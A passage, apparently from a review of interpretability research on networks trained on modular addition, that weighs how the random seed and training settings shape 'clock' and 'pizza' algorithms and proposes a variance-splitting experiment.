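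However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues pooled the neurons from all the networks of each design to compare designs, so their phase data don't show whether the seed occasionally produces a different kind of network. If 5 per cent of the pooled neurons had clearly unequal phases, for example, they could be about 26 of the 512 neurons in every network, or all the neurons in about 35 of the 703 networks. Only in the second case would the seed occasionally produce a different kind of network. The team's shape tests found mostly discs in the first layer of transformers, which makes the second case less likely, but reporting the phases for each network would settle the question.

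In concatenating networks, the scatter itself is predictable, but its exact pattern is not, since only some clusters form an even grid.

The seed has a much larger effect on whether the logits depend on a−b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight decay and width for all their networks with trainable attention, so the seed must have caused the wide spread in those networks' distance irrelevance.

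The team attributes the variation in distance irrelevance to how well a network's frequencies complement each other and how far its neurons depart from equal phases. If that is right, two networks with the same mechanism can get different scores because one network's frequencies complement each other better. A difference in distance irrelevance would then not always mean a difference in algorithm.

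Strong universality fails here because the output pattern varies between runs, even with the same architecture and training settings. Weak universality is compatible with the results, since simple neurons with different phases, together with companion waves, can produce a continuous range of patterns. Weak universality would need a wider definition if attention contributes a separate multiplication in some runs.

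### Whether the general scheme holds

McCracken and colleagues came closest to testing seeds and settings together in their replacement experiments, because a combination of learning rate and weight decay passed only if all ten of its seeds passed.

This is a demanding test, but the result for any one combination is still uncertain. If a quarter of all seeds produced networks that failed, ten random seeds would all pass about 6 per cent of the time. So many combinations passed that such a high failure rate is unlikely across the grid. A failed combination is harder to interpret, because anywhere from one to all ten of its seeds may have failed.

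The seed affects some details, such as whether a network contains fine-tuning neurons, though the team does not know how the settings contribute to this. The rare networks with a single frequency are a clearer exception to the scheme. Outside the extreme settings that produce them, periodic neurons with several frequencies appear so regularly that the evidence supports strong universality for the aCRT. Universality is easier to support because the scheme leaves the frequencies, the phases and the dependence on a−b unspecified.

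### Separating the seed from the settings

None of these studies measured clock-like and pizza-like behaviour over many seeds at each of several attention rates. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used many seeds but tested only the lowest and highest rates, while Zhong and colleagues covered the whole range but did not deliberately repeat any setting.

A suitable experiment might use eleven attention rates from 0 to 1, four values of weight decay and 50 seeds for each combination. That makes 2,200 networks, fewer than the 2,812 that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained for their phase distributions. For each network, the experimenter would record its frequencies, its phase differences and its distance irrelevance, including networks without circular embeddings. The variance of any of these quantities then splits into two parts:

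total variance = variance of the averages for each setting + average variance within a setting.

The last term is the seed's contribution. Its share depends on which settings the experiment includes. Suppose that no network becomes a clock at attention rate 0, half do at 0.5, and all do at 1. With equal numbers of runs at each rate, the shares would be:

| Attention rates included | Share due to settings | Share due to seed |
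|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 only | 0% | 100% |

A single percentage for the seed's influence would therefore mean little without the range of settings used to calculate it. It would be more informative to report the proportion of clocks and the spread of scores at each attention rate.

The spread across seeds could also show whether clocks and pizzas form separate groups. If the seed determines which of two algorithms a network learns, distance irrelevance at an intermediate attention rate should cluster around a low and a high value, with few networks in between. If the networks vary continuously, or many are hybrids, most scores should lie in the middle.

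The experimenter could also reuse the same initial weights and training pairs at every attention rate, because changing the rate does not change the size of the weight matrices. This would not work for width, since a wider network needs additional weights. Following one seed from attention rate 0 to 1 would show whether distance irrelevance jumps at some point or rises steadily. An average over many seeds can hide the difference, because sharp jumps at different attention rates average to a smooth curve.
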